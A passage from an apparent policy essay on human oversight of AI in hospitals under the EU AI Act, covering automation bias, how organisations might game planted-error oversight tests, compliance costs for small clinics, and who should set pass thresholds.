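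The AI Act could produce the same result. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for preventing over-reliance between developers and deployers. The Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of the danger, but awareness doesn't ensure that overseers catch errors. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns small companies that many of them will offer only an organisational chart as proof of oversight. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one specialist complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea".

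One easy improvement is to have staff record their own judgement before they see the system's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with measures of this kind than with explanations, though they liked the measures less. The hospital group could do this for one referral in twenty, and for all referrals that mention a symptom of cancer.

### Gaming and the cost to small organisations

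Hospitals have gamed simpler tests than these. In 2003 the British government judged emergency departments in England on how many patients they dealt with within four hours during one week announced in advance. In a survey by the doctors' union, many departments said they had brought in temporary staff for the week, and some had cancelled routine operations. A hospital that was told in advance about its 48-hour trial could do the same.

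Keeping the date secret would help. Letting an outsider choose the planted errors would help too, because a manager who wants to pass will pick mistakes that anyone would notice. A deployer could also split one large contract into five so that each exit cost stays under the limit. To prevent that, the auditor should add together everything the organisation buys from one supplier, including products that run the supplier's model under another company's name.

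Making the tests affordable is harder. If a small clinic spent 60 hours a year on them at $40 an hour, they would cost $2,400, more than the $1,800 a year it would pay for five AI subscriptions at $30 a month each. The hospital group could spend 1,000 hours on them for $40,000, or 5% of its system's price. The full standard would therefore favour large organisations, much as owning a server does.

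European Union lawmakers faced the same difficulty and relaxed some requirements. In 2026 they weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because it burdened small firms. Deployers will also be able to reuse parts of their data protection assessment in a rights assessment, and fill in a standard questionnaire. This saves time, but a form that one person can finish in an afternoon can also become another formality.

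A small clinic could instead work one morning a month without AI, export its data once a year and open the files somewhere else, and let any patient ask for a person. A regional association could run the planted-error test for all the clinics that use the same product and share the results. Small clinics should not be completely exempt, because a thousand of them may all depend on one hosted model.

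### Who sets the pass levels

Whoever sets figures such as 80% or 90 days makes much of the decision. In the EU, technical committees hold a good deal of that power. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies in 2023 for detailed standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published one standard, on how developers should manage quality. Engineers are the right people to say how to measure an error rate, but they have no special knowledge of how long a patient who refuses a machine should have to wait.

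Illich wanted the people affected to set such limits through politics, and there is some evidence that they can. In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, with 36 members in total, spent several days hearing from experts and then weighed an AI system's accuracy against how well its decisions could be explained. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report that the jurors preferred accuracy in the medical cases, on strokes and kidney transplants, but valued explanations at least as highly in recruitment and criminal justice. This suggests that ordinary people can distinguish between such cases and do not always choose more control for themselves.

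It would make sense to divide the job. A regulator could set the minimum for safety, because patients in every district deserve the same protection and few panels can judge an error rate. The panel of patients and staff could decide how refusal should work in their own hospital. The ministry that funds the hospitals could set the limits on exit costs and on working without AI, since it would have to deal with the consequences if the hospitals all failed in the same week. It would also have to pay for what it demands, or hospitals would soon ask for a lower pass level.
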